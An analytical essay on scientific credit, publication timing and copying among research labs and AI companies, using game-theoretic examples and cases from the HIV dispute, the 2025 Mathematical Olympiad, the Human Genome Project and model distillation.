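But a scientist who publishes half a solution may help a rival finish it and take most of the credit, so the rule also encourages people to hide partial results. Suppose two equally able scientists are working on a project with two stages of equal difficulty. Their chance of a breakthrough in any week doesn't depend on how long they have worked. One has just finished the first stage, which is worth a fraction *c* of the total credit.

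If she publishes, she gets *c* at once and has an even chance of being first to finish the second stage, so she can expect *c* + (1 − *c*)/2. If she keeps quiet, she has an even chance of finishing the second stage before her rival finishes the first, in which case she gets everything. Otherwise the rival publishes the first stage and takes *c*, and they race on equal terms for the rest. Overall, she can expect 1/2 + (1 − *c*)/4 from keeping quiet.

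She does better by publishing if *c* is more than a third. With *c* at 50%, she expects 0.75 from publishing and 0.625 from keeping quiet. With *c* at 10%, she expects 0.55 from publishing and 0.725 from keeping quiet, so she hides her progress. If she thinks her rival would also hide the first stage, she should publish only if *c* is more than a half.

The philosopher Remco Heesen has proved more generally that scientists who care only about credit have an incentive to share each stage of their work if earlier stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as later ones. Academic research may often meet this condition, but AI companies are much less likely to, because they make most of their profit after the last stage, when they have a product to sell.

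AI companies also combine science and technology, two institutions that Barba Navaretti and colleagues describe as having opposite rules. In their account, scientific knowledge is for everyone to use and researchers are expected to disclose it promptly and completely, while technological knowledge is private capital that people are expected to keep secret. A researcher at an AI lab may want to publish for her reputation while her employer wants her to keep quiet. Dasgupta and David thought that repeated dealings and strong norms keep many of the priority rule's problems in check, according to AcaWiki's *Toward a new economics of science*, a summary of their 1994 paper. Those norms are likely to be weaker among companies that don't depend on one another's approval.

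### When sharing changes who wins

Suppose two labs are looking for the same thing, and lab A makes discoveries at a rate of 3 a year and lab B at a rate of 1 a year. A's chance of being first is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, and the average wait until one of them succeeds is three months. If the labs share what they know and both rates double, A's chance is still 75% (6/8), but the average wait falls to six weeks. Strevens used a model of this kind to argue that self-interested scientists should agree to share everything, because they all get a better chance of succeeding before time runs out and nobody's odds of beating the others get worse.

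The argument fails if sharing helps one lab more than the other. Suppose A already knows most of what B can teach it, so sharing raises A's rate only to 3.6 but raises B's to 2. The average wait still falls, to about nine weeks, but A's chance of being first drops to 3.6/5.6, or 64%. If A cares only about being first, it will refuse to share. B might then stop sharing too, even though the discovery would have come sooner if both had shared.

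A strong outsider can make sharing worthwhile for A. If a third lab that takes no part in the sharing works at rate *z*, A's chance of winning is 3/(4 + *z*) without sharing and 3.6/(5.6 + *z*) with it. Sharing is better for A if *z* is greater than 4, so the outsider must be faster than A and B combined. At *z* = 6, sharing raises A's chance from 30% to 31%. Rivals who both fear a third party therefore have more reason to pool their work, though the benefit to the stronger rival may be small.

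A and B could also agree in advance how to split the credit. Suppose there is no third lab, but their funder may lose patience and end the project, at a rate of 1 a year. Without sharing, A succeeds with probability 3/5 and B with probability 1/5. Sharing raises the chance that one of them succeeds from 80% to about 85%. If they agree that A gets 75% of the credit whoever finishes, A's expected credit rises from 0.60 to 0.64 of the total, and B's rises from 0.20 to 0.21.

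This bargain depends on the labs agreeing about their odds. Sharing increases the chance of success by only about 6%, so no split will satisfy both labs if their estimates of their own chances of beating the other add up to more than 106%. If A thinks it has an 80% chance and B thinks it has a 30% chance, the total is 110% and they can't agree. People who lead ambitious labs probably tend to overrate their own chances, which would make such disagreements common.

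Safety findings should be easier to share than capability findings, because a lab that learns how to prevent an accident doesn't necessarily finish the race any sooner. But some methods that make a model obey its users better also make it more useful, and a lab that discovers one may want to keep it secret.

### What it costs to come second

Many scientists fear being "scooped" by someone who publishes first. Hill and Stein measured the damage using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Biologists usually deposit a structure there soon after they submit a paper about it. The archive hides the data until about the time of publication, typically two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same structure before either can see the other's, they must have worked independently, and the team whose structure comes out first wins.

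Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. But the loser still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers appeared, and it shrank to 4% when Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal.

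The scientists expected much worse. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them to imagine they had submitted a paper and might lose the race to publish it.

| | What scientists expected | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that the losing team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Such fears could lead researchers to refuse to share when sharing would be worth the risk. The danger is greater for beginners, since new scientists who lost a race received 34% fewer citations to their later work, compared with 16% fewer for veterans. Reputation also affects who gets the credit. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations the two papers received, while an obscure lab that beat a well-known one got only 46%. A small partner in a joint project therefore has reason to worry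 that readers will credit the famous partner whatever the agreement says.

The outcome of these races was not random, but Hill and Stein found it very hard to predict from the teams' characteristics, so differences in ability probably explain little of the gap. The penalty may be larger or smaller in other fields. A protein has one correct structure, so a second paper on it is easier to replace than a second paper in a subject with many possible answers. Citations are also a poor measure of what an AI company would lose, since a rival that released its product first could take its customers.

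Racing also lowers the quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), the same two economists used what was already known about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Teams were 60% more likely to race to determine structures near the top of this scale than structures near the bottom. They finished those near the top more than two months faster, but these structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on technical measures of quality that researchers can't easily manipulate.

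Promising proteins might be harder to study, which could explain the lower quality of work on them. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing. The drop in quality for more promising proteins was smaller in these groups, as expected if competition was part of the cause. In a separate survey experiment, scientists who imagined a very competitive project said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

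Later teams eventually made up for most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Unlike a careless protein structure, which can wait for correction, a careless AI system might already be in use by the time someone corrects it.

### The fight over HIV

The dispute between Robert Gallo of the US National Cancer Institute and Luc Montagnier of the Pasteur Institute in Paris began as cooperation. Gallo recalls in *A reflection on HIV/AIDS research after 25 years* that early in 1983 he sent Montagnier antibodies and a growth factor for keeping blood cells alive. The French group used them in its search for the cause of AIDS. According to Vahlne (2009), in *A historical reflection on the discovery of human retroviruses*, Montagnier's colleague Françoise Barré-Sinoussi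 had learned to culture these blood cells in Gallo's laboratory, and Gallo recommended the French group's paper to *Science*, which published it in May 1983. The paper described a new virus, which the group called LAV.

The Pasteur Institute sent samples of LAV to Gallo's laboratory in July and September. With the September shipment, Gallo's colleague Mikulas Popovic signed an agreement not to use the virus for any industrial purpose without the institute's written consent. That autumn, Popovic began mixing samples from several American patients, hoping to get a strain that grew well enough to supply a blood test. One did, and the Americans called it HTLV-IIIB.

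In April 1984, the US government announced that Gallo had found the cause of AIDS, and it applied for a patent on his blood test. Gallo's four papers, published in *Science* in May, presented much stronger evidence than the French had that the virus caused AIDS. But the Pasteur Institute had applied for an American patent on its own test more than four months before Gallo did. In May 1985, the US patent office granted Gallo's patent while the French application was still pending.

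The French and American viruses then turned out to be almost identical, although HIV samples from different patients vary a great deal. Gallo first suggested that Montagnier's laboratory had contaminated its cultures with the American virus. The Pasteur Institute concluded that the Americans had used LAV, and in December 1985 it sued the US government for breach of contract. It said that failing to defend its rights "would create a dangerous precedent threatening scientific ethics", according to the Los Angeles Times' *French Suing U.S. in Fight for Royalties on AIDS Test*.

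President Reagan and Prime Minister Jacques Chirac announced a settlement on 31 March 1987. The two institutions would share the patent, and each would pay 80% of its royalties into a new foundation for AIDS research, according to Reagan's remarks (Reagan Library, 1987). The foundation would distribute the money. In *U.S., France Settle AIDS Test Dispute*, the Los Angeles Times reported that the quarrel had soured relations between American and French researchers.

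The settlement lasted only as long as both sides believed the account of events it was based on. After the *Chicago Tribune* suggested in 1989 that Gallo had stolen the virus, American authorities began several investigations. In 1991, Gallo conceded that HTLV-IIIB was the French virus and blamed accidental contamination. Genetic tests then showed that a fast-growing virus from another patient had already accidentally contaminated the Pasteur Institute's cultures in Paris, and that Montagnier's group had unknowingly sent it out under the wrong name. By Montagnier's account, it also contaminated cultures in at least six other laboratories.

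Vahlne, a Swedish virologist who takes Gallo's side, argues that Gallo had no motive to steal the virus because his laboratory had already isolated it from 48 people and had five strains growing in permanent cell lines. This makes deliberate theft less plausible, but it doesn't settle whether Gallo gave the French enough credit. According to a 1994 memorandum from the government's Office of Inspector General, Gallo rewrote Popovic's paper over his objections and removed a passage describing how Popovic had used the French virus as a reference in early experiments. Popovic gave drafts to his sister in Czechoslovakia in case he ever had to prove that he had tried to credit the French fairly.

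The Cancer Letter's *HHS 'Investigative Memorandum' Revives Controversy Over AIDS Virus, Royalties* (1994) published the memorandum's chronology, along with a reply from Gallo's lawyer, who called the document "riddled with errors". A government office had earlier found both Gallo and Popovic guilty of misconduct, but an appeals board cleared Popovic in November 1993, and the office then withdrew its charges against Gallo. According to Vahlne, part of the case against Popovic depended on whether "ND" in a table meant "not done" or "not determinable".

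The accusation of plagiarism therefore failed, but the French had a better case on the other two points. If the Inspector General's chronology is right, Gallo's papers gave them too little credit. The Americans had also, perhaps unknowingly, built a commercial test with a virus they had promised not to use commercially.

By the end of 1993, the American patent had produced $36.8 million in royalties and the French one $5.7 million. Of the combined total, the United States received $20.1 million, the Pasteur Institute $13.9 million and the foundation $8.5 million. Maxime Schwartz, the institute's director, said it had accepted these terms only because American officials had insisted that there were two viruses. In June 1994, he warned that cooperation between the two institutions, and among scientists generally, would suffer great damage unless there was "no penalty for having shared information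 and strains".

Schwartz was asking for more money at the time, so his warning is not impartial evidence that scientists had become less willing to share. But he was right about the incentive not to share. The Pasteur Institute had sent a rival its most valuable sample and then spent nine years trying to get credit for it. In July 1994, the Americans agreed to pay the French more. *The French Connection*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, treated this as an admission that the Americans had used the French virus without proper credit.

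In 2008, Barré-Sinoussi and Montagnier received a share of the Nobel Prize in medicine for discovering HIV, as Lever and Berkhout (2008) reported in *2008 Nobel prize in Medicine for discoverers of HIV*. Gallo received no share. Relations between Gallo and Montagnier had improved enough by 2003 for them to publish a joint history of the discovery.

### Who invented deep learning?

The longest-running credit dispute in AI concerns deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies today's models. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, helped invent long short-term memory, a widely used type of network, in the 1990s. In 2015, he accused Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of crediting one another in a review of the field while leaving out earlier pioneers such as Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with several layers in Ukraine in the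 1960s. Schmidhuber made similar complaints after the three won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and again when Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics.

LeCun replied in 2016 that Schmidhuber was obsessed with recognition and kept claiming credit he didn't deserve. Hinton wrote in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, the standard way to work out how to adjust a network's connections. He said people in other fields had discovered it much earlier. Schmidhuber also says his work from the early 1990s anticipated generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors discussed one of Schmidhuber's earlier methods in their 2014 paper and explained how they thought theirs differed.

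Schmidhuber has called some of this plagiarism, but most of his evidence concerns missing citations. A person who rediscovers an idea independently hasn't plagiarised it, although she should credit the earlier inventor once she learns of the earlier work. In assigning credit, Schmidhuber emphasises who published an idea first, while his opponents give more weight to whoever made it work and persuaded others to use it.

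The argument has been bitter, but it is hard to find a joint project that failed because of it. The ideas had been public for decades and anyone could use them, so neither side had much to withhold. In the HIV case, by contrast, the French had handed over a physical sample, and valuable patents depended on it.

### Models with hidden origins

Copying can be easier to prove with a trained model. In May 2024, two Stanford students and a third developer released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They said they had trained it for less than $500 and that it rivalled much larger models. Other developers soon noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest, with some names changed.

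The most convincing evidence was that Llama3-V could read Chinese characters on bamboo strips more than two thousand years old, and made mistakes similar to those of the MiniCPM model. The MiniCPM team had trained its model to read them using scans that it had labelled itself and never published. The two students apologised in early June, said that the third developer had written the code, and took the model down.

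This was plagiarism even though MiniCPM was open to everyone. Its licence would have let the developers build on it if they had followed the terms and credited its source. The copying came to light within days, and ModelBest and Tsinghua got the credit back. They went on publishing open models, so the episode doesn't seem to have made them more secretive.

A 2025 accusation against Huawei was harder to resolve. An anonymous group called HonestAGI compared statistics from the internal parameters of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B and reported a correlation of 0.927. It concluded that Huawei had adapted Alibaba's model instead of training its own from scratch. Huawei denied this and said it had used some open-source code and followed the licences. A high correlation is a reason to investigate, but it can't prove copying unless investigators know how similar independently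 trained models usually are.

Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool, presented Composer 2 as its own model in March 2026 without mentioning where it came from. A user found a label in the system that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi and done a great deal of further training, and one of its founders admitted that leaving this out of the announcement had been a mistake. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partner. The two companies could settle the matter in public within days because Cursor already had a licence to use the model and had only failed to credit it.

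Distilling a model from a rival's answers leaves less obvious traces than starting from the rival's weights, so the rival's claim to credit is even harder to establish.

### Who gets credit for a proof?

AI-assisted mathematics creates new ways to misattribute a discovery. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and the British mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a "dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which his website listed as open only because he hadn't known about those papers. The executive deleted the post.

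The announcement credited GPT-5 with work that mathematicians had already published. Nobody had plagiarised their papers, since GPT-5 had correctly identified them as the source. But the announcement also obscured the model's real achievement, which was finding old solutions under different terminology. This can save a researcher months of work.

The mistake doesn't seem to have stopped mathematicians from using AI on the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao later set up a public list of AI contributions to them. It separates new solutions from those a model found in the literature, and notes when a result that seemed new turns out to have a precedent. The separate dispute over the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad was about when companies announced their results, not about who solved the problems.

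Credit is also harder to divide when a mathematician and a company's model solve a problem together. The mathematician may have chosen the problem and steered the model, while the company supplied the model and perhaps a lot of computing power. A company that wants to advertise its model has a reason to play down the mathematician's part, and a mathematician who wants recognition has a reason to play down the model's. Unless they record who suggested what, other people must rely mostly on the two parties' own accounts.

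### Sharing credit before the quarrel starts

Many journals now require a contribution statement, which lists what each author did. A common version has fourteen roles, including designing the study, writing software and analysing data. This can protect a junior researcher who would otherwise be overshadowed by a famous co-author. But the authors write the statement themselves, so it works only if they can agree. It also does nothing for a rival team outside the paper, as the French were when Gallo's articles appeared.

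Some journals, including *PLOS Biology*, offer a grace period in which they will still consider a paper after a rival has published the same result. Hill and Stein's figures suggest that this could help a lot, since most of the loss of citations came from the losing team having to publish in a less prestigious journal. Deposits in the Protein Data Bank also help address the old problem that a loser might copy the winner. A team that deposited its result before the winner's became public can prove that it didn't copy, and can fairly claim a share of the credit. AI labs could make similar sealed and dated deposits of safety findings.

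Credit for partial results would make early disclosure more attractive, but that credit may have to be large. In the earlier example of a two-stage project, a scientist keeps her first-stage result secret when that stage is worth only 10% of the total credit. A prize for publishing it would have to be worth more than 35% of all the credit originally on offer to change her mind, even if she expects her rival to publish too. For an AI company, the later stages may be worth billions of dollars, more than any journal or prize committee could offer.

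A contract can specify who may use shared material and how to divide the credit and income. But the agreement Popovic signed in 1983 didn't prevent the HIV dispute, because his laboratory apparently didn't know which virus it was growing. Partners who exchange models or data therefore also need reliable records of where everything came from, kept from before anyone knows whether the work will be valuable.

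## What happens when one party publishes before the agreed date?

Partners who announce a result on the same day can avoid a quarrel over who was first, which matters a great deal under the priority rule. But an agreed date tempts each partner to publish a little early.

### The release-date game

Suppose two labs, A and B, have reached the same result and agree to announce it together. If both wait for the date, each gets 50 units of attention. If one goes first, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both publish early, neither has a head start and they get 50 each. A lab that breaks the agreement also loses *c*, which covers lost trust, bad press and any penalty in the contract. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

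| | B waits | B publishes early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 − *c* |
| **A publishes early** | 80 − *c*, 20 | 50 − *c*, 50 − *c* |

If B waits, A gets 80 − *c* by publishing early and 50 by waiting. If B publishes early, A gets 50 − *c* by publishing early too and 20 by waiting. A gains 30 − *c* either way, so publishing early is better for A if *c* is below 30. At *c* = 10, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both publish early and get 40 each, though they would have got 50 each if both had waited.

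Trust doesn't help here, but it can if people mostly blame a lab that breaks the agreement alone. Suppose a lab loses 40 if it breaks the agreement alone but only 10 if both labs break it. Publishing early is then worth 40 to A whether or not B waits, while waiting is worth 50 if B waits and 20 if it doesn't. This is a stag hunt, and A should wait if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will.

The 80–20 split is probably too unequal for science. Citations in Hill and Stein's protein races split 56–44, so a loss of 6 from publishing early would be enough to keep both labs waiting. But the scientists they surveyed expected a split closer to 71–29, which would require a loss of 21. Labs act on what they expect, so overestimating the disadvantage of coming second makes them less likely to keep to an agreed date.

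More participants also make early publication harder to deter. If five labs share the attention equally, each gets 20 by waiting. If a lab that publishes first still gets 80, *c* must be at least 60 to deter it.

### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. AI companies have tested their models on these problems for years. Oliver Nash, who worked with Google DeepMind's team in 2024, wrote in the discussion thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025) that the team had promised to share nothing until that year's contest had finished.

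The organisers of the 2025 Olympiad coordinated officially with some AI companies for the first time. Judges certified those companies' results and asked them to publish on 28 July, nine days after the closing ceremony, according to a Reuters report in GDN Online. Three weeks before the ceremony, in another thread, *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had worried about "possible chaos". Nobody knew then which companies would take part, or which would keep quiet if their models did badly.

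OpenAI was not in the official programme. In posts collected by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the IMO had emailed the company about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it a version in that form. OpenAI ran its own test of an experimental model and had three former medallists grade the answers.

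At about 6 p.m. local time on Saturday 19 July, OpenAI announced that its model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The students had received their medals less than an hour earlier, according to a volunteer grader's blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025). At the celebration dinner that followed, employees of another AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot. *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* describes similar requests at the closing party and notes that real marks depend on confidential marking schemes and discussion among several coordinators.

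Google DeepMind announced on Monday 21 July that its model had also scored 35 by solving the same five problems. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, told Reuters that the competition had let cooperating companies publish that day. The organisers had therefore moved the date forward by a week, two days after a company outside the arrangement published. Harmonic, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics, waited until 28 July as planned, nine days after the first gold-level result. It then released *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, with computer-checked proofs.

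### What had OpenAI promised?

Brown said that OpenAI spoke to an IMO board member before announcing and waited until after the award ceremony, as the board member asked. He added that "at no point did anyone request that we announce later than that." Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave a different impression, saying the IMO Board had originally asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved.

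Joseph Myers, who was at the Olympiad, discussed the announcement with the IMO's secretary general at the closing party. With her permission, he reported in the *Blind Speculation* thread that the jury and coordinators generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results so soon. The coordinators generally believed companies should wait at least a week. Jackson (2025), in *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, found that some people put the required wait at a week and others at ten days. The coordinator who described the closing party wrote that no formal agreements governed AI participation.

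These accounts conflict less than they seem. The organisers may have asked the cooperating companies to wait until 28 July, while one board member asked OpenAI to wait only until the ceremony was over. Hassabis didn't say that anyone had passed the Board's request on to OpenAI. So OpenAI probably broke no promise, though it could easily have asked what the other companies had agreed to.

OpenAI had less to lose by going first because it had stayed out of the programme. If Google had published on Saturday, it would have broken its word and angered the organisers who were certifying its result. OpenAI had already given up certification and had promised nothing beyond the ceremony, so it risked little except disapproval. Suppose publishing early carried a penalty of 10 for OpenAI and 40 for Google. OpenAI gets 70 by going first and 50 by waiting. If OpenAI goes first, Google gets 20 by waiting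 and 10 by publishing early too. In equilibrium, OpenAI publishes early and Google waits, so Google does worse despite having made the firmer commitment.

The organisers then removed Google's disadvantage by letting it publish on Monday. Willison thought OpenAI had still beaten Google "in terms of publicity". But OpenAI's two-day lead probably won it far less than 80% of the attention, since articles such as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) and The Independent's *DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold* covered both results together. Google, unlike OpenAI, could also advertise an official grade. The students may have lost the most, because the media wrote about AI instead of them, according to the volunteer grader.

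### The Olympiad a year later

The dispute made organisers of other contests more cautious. When the committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) discussed AI companies invited to compete at its event, one member described the "immense backlash" in mathematics as a cautionary tale, according to the IOI's *ic 2025 jul minutes* (2025).

The 2026 Mathematical Olympiad closed in Shanghai on 20 July (IMO, 2026). Two days later, Huawei said its model had achieved a perfect score, and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, announced the same result that week. They were the first AI developers to announce results, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to answer within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded its solutions, so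 it was inside the official process, unlike OpenAI the year before. Huawei still announced much sooner after the ceremony than the nine days the organisers had wanted in 2025.

Labs also had less to gain from publishing first. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four AI models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, and all four scored 42 out of 42. Labs can hardly keep a result secret until an agreed date if an outsider can reproduce it in a few hours.

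### The race for the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990, with public and charitable money, to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. In February 1996, its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that their laboratories would put any stretch longer than 1,000 letters into public databases without an embargo, preferably within 24 hours. These Bermuda principles stopped laboratories from hoarding data and removed the temptation to publish early, since there was no agreed date to wait for.

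But the principles bound only those who accepted them. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon named Celera, that would finish the genome in three years and sell access to its database. Celera could download the public project's data as they appeared but kept its own human data for paying subscribers. It sequenced the genome about five times over, then added public data equivalent to almost three more readings.

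The public project was in effect cooperating with a rival that gave little back. It could continue because it cared more about making the genome public than about being first. But it still raced, and brought its deadline for a rough draft forward to the spring of 2000.

The two sides discussed combining their data but couldn't agree on how long Celera should control commercial use of the result. In March 2000, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funded much of the public work, gave the press a confidential letter about the disagreement, which angered Celera. Ari Patrinos, an official at the US Department of Energy, then invited Venter and Francis Collins, who led the American side of the public project, to talk at his home.

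On 26 June 2000, Venter and Collins announced their draft genomes together at the White House, beside President Clinton. Neither had a finished genome or a published paper. Both sides probably kept to the date because the wait was short, neither could be sure of winning, and *c* would have been very high for a lab that upstaged the President.

Celera and the public project didn't manage to publish together in the same journal. *Science* agreed to print Celera's paper while the company kept the data on its own website, where academics could freely download up to a million letters a week and companies faced stricter terms. The public project's leaders thought that scientists who published a sequence should deposit it in a public database, and they sent their own paper to *Nature*. It appeared on 15 February 2001, a day before Celera's, with the two sides still disagreeing about who could use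 the data.

Celera's restrictions seem to have slowed later research. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. She estimated that Celera's control over its genes reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, even though that control ended within about two years, when the public project sequenced the same genes. This is some of the best evidence that rapid release benefits the public.

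### Protecting those who share early

Researchers who release their data quickly risk having someone else use it to publish the main findings first. In January 2003, the Wellcome Trust brought scientists, funders and journal editors together in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to address this problem. They agreed that large projects should keep releasing data before publication, and they gave each group responsibilities.

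Producers would publish an early description of the project and say what they planned to analyse. Users would cite the source and let the producers publish the first overall analysis. Funders would support the system, and journal editors and referees would help uphold it.

Under the Fort Lauderdale agreement, other scientists could start work on the data at once, but its producers kept the right to publish first, which was their main reward. The agreement relied on courtesy. It had no penalties, and even someone who had never heard of it could download the data. Participants at a 2009 meeting in Toronto suggested that producers should normally keep this right for no more than a year, since an open-ended claim could discourage useful work.

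A signed agreement gives producers stronger protection. In 2009, Yale researchers published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that linked a gene called PKNOX2 to addiction in women. They had used data from an archive run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), under terms that prohibited users from publishing before 23 September. The paper came out before that date, and they retracted it within weeks because of its timing, not the quality of the science. They published a version in another journal in 2011.

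Losing a paper and more than a year is a heavy penalty for an academic, and the NIH could impose something like it because it knew who had the data and what they had signed. It later stopped relying on users' promises to delay publication for new genomic data. Under a policy it announced in 2014, the archive can hold data back for up to six months, so users can't publish early because they don't yet have the data. After that, they may publish whenever they like.

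### Broken promises, leaks and open publication

A larger penalty might deter a partner from choosing private gain over the agreement and publishing early, but an accidental leak involves no such choice. In July 2012, two rival teams at CERN, the European physics laboratory, were due to present their evidence for the Higgs boson on the same day. The day before, CERN accidentally posted a video about one team's discovery on its website. The joint presentation went ahead, and the teams later published their papers side by side. Harsher penalties would have done little to prevent the mistake, and retaliation would have damaged a partnership in which nobody had tried to cheat.

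Deliberate open publication, as under the Bermuda principles, breaks no promise. A lab that announces in advance that it will publish everything immediately may annoy its rivals, but they can plan for it. OpenAI's Olympiad announcement is harder to classify. It was deliberate and disappointed people who had expected restraint, but OpenAI had apparently never agreed to the date.

Breaking an embargo can also be the right thing to do. In January 2020, the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen had the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, but the authorities had told laboratories not to publish such information without permission. On 11 January, he let a colleague in Australia post it online. Officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. By 13 January, the American company Moderna and the NIH had used the sequence to settle on a vaccine design. An AI lab that discovers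 a dangerous flaw in models already in use could face a similar choice if its partners want to keep the flaw secret until a convenient date.

The public had much less to gain from hearing about the Olympiad nine days early. OpenAI posted its model's proofs, so anyone could check them at once, and outside scrutiny is a good reason to publish. But waiting could have brought more scrutiny, because if companies sign up before a test and all report on the same day, the public also learns about the failures. A company that tests its model privately can say nothing if the model does badly. Myers (2025) argued, in a discussion of Harmonic's results, that scientists who publicise an AI's successes should disclose its failures too.

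Early publication mainly damages the trust of those who waited. Google and Harmonic did what the organisers asked and published second and third. A company in their position might reasonably stay out of the next agreement or insist on a shorter wait.

An agreement could protect such companies by letting everyone else publish as soon as one party does. If that reduced the first lab's advantage from an 80–20 split to 55–45, a loss of 5 would be enough to deter it, instead of 30. The Olympiad's organisers did let the other companies publish, but only after two days. A rule written in advance could have let Google publish within the hour, even though OpenAI had never agreed to anything.

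## How do rivals copy each other's models, and what does copying change?

A company can reverse-engineer a rival's finished product without the rival's consent. Governments do the same with weapons, and one government left an unusually clear record of how much work copying takes.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

During the Second World War, the United States twice refused to supply the Soviet Union with the B-29, the newest American heavy bomber. But in 1944, several B-29s made emergency landings on Soviet territory during the air war against Japan. The Soviet Union, which was still neutral in that war, ignored American demands to return them and sent three to Moscow. Stalin told the designer Andrei Tupolev to stop work on his own bomber and copy the American one as fast as possible.

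Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept the third as a standard to check against. They had a design to copy, but they still had to learn how to make it. American sheet metal was sized in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet metal in millimetres, so they had to rework the structure to suit the thicknesses they could get. Factories had to produce alloys that were new to the country. The engineers didn't copy the American engines, because a Soviet design was already well advanced. About 900 factories and institutes took part, and they made 105,000 drawings.

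The copy, called the Tu-4, weighed less than 1% more than the B-29. It first flew in May 1947, four years and eight months after the original. It could reach Chicago or Los Angeles on a one-way flight, which alarmed the US Air Force. The Soviet Union built 847 and learned a great deal about making large modern aircraft. But the Americans were already flying jet bombers by the time the Tu-4 entered service in large numbers, and the Soviet Union began replacing it with its own jet in 1954.

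A lab that copies an AI model usually has less to work from than Tupolev had when he copied the B-29 bomber. An employee who takes the weights has the whole model, but everyone else can see only what it writes.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, called the student, to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, called the teacher, without copying its weights. The student is usually a capable model already, because it is much easier to add skills to a trained model by distillation than to create one from scratch.

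The developer starts with many questions that exercise the skills it wants, such as fixing faulty programs. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then discards the bad answers, which it can find by running a program to see if it works, comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution, or having another model grade an essay.

Finally, the developer trains the student to reproduce the answers that are left. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*, training tries to minimise the loss

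*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote next, and the sum runs over all *n* tokens. A token that the student gives a probability of 25% adds −ln 0.25, or 1.39, to the sum, while one it gives 90% adds 0.11. Training adjusts the student's weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, and the student learns to write what the teacher would have written.

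A lab that distils its own model can do this more efficiently, because it can see the probability *q*(*v*) that the teacher gave to each possible token *v*. The lab trains the student to minimise −Σ *q*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*) at each position, where *p*(*v*) is the student's probability for *v*. This sum is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher gave two words probabilities of 55% and 40%, the student learns about both from one example, whereas a rival usually sees only the word the teacher produced.

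The teacher model can also score several answers that the student model generates. Training then makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. This is reinforcement learning with rewards from the teacher, and the student no longer has to imitate the teacher's wording.

Some Chinese researchers have published accounts of using OpenAI's models to train others. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and Meituan described using GPT-4o to write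 plans for teams of AI agents, so that a smaller model could learn to organise them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because one expensive query can be used many times.

### What a student learns, and what it misses

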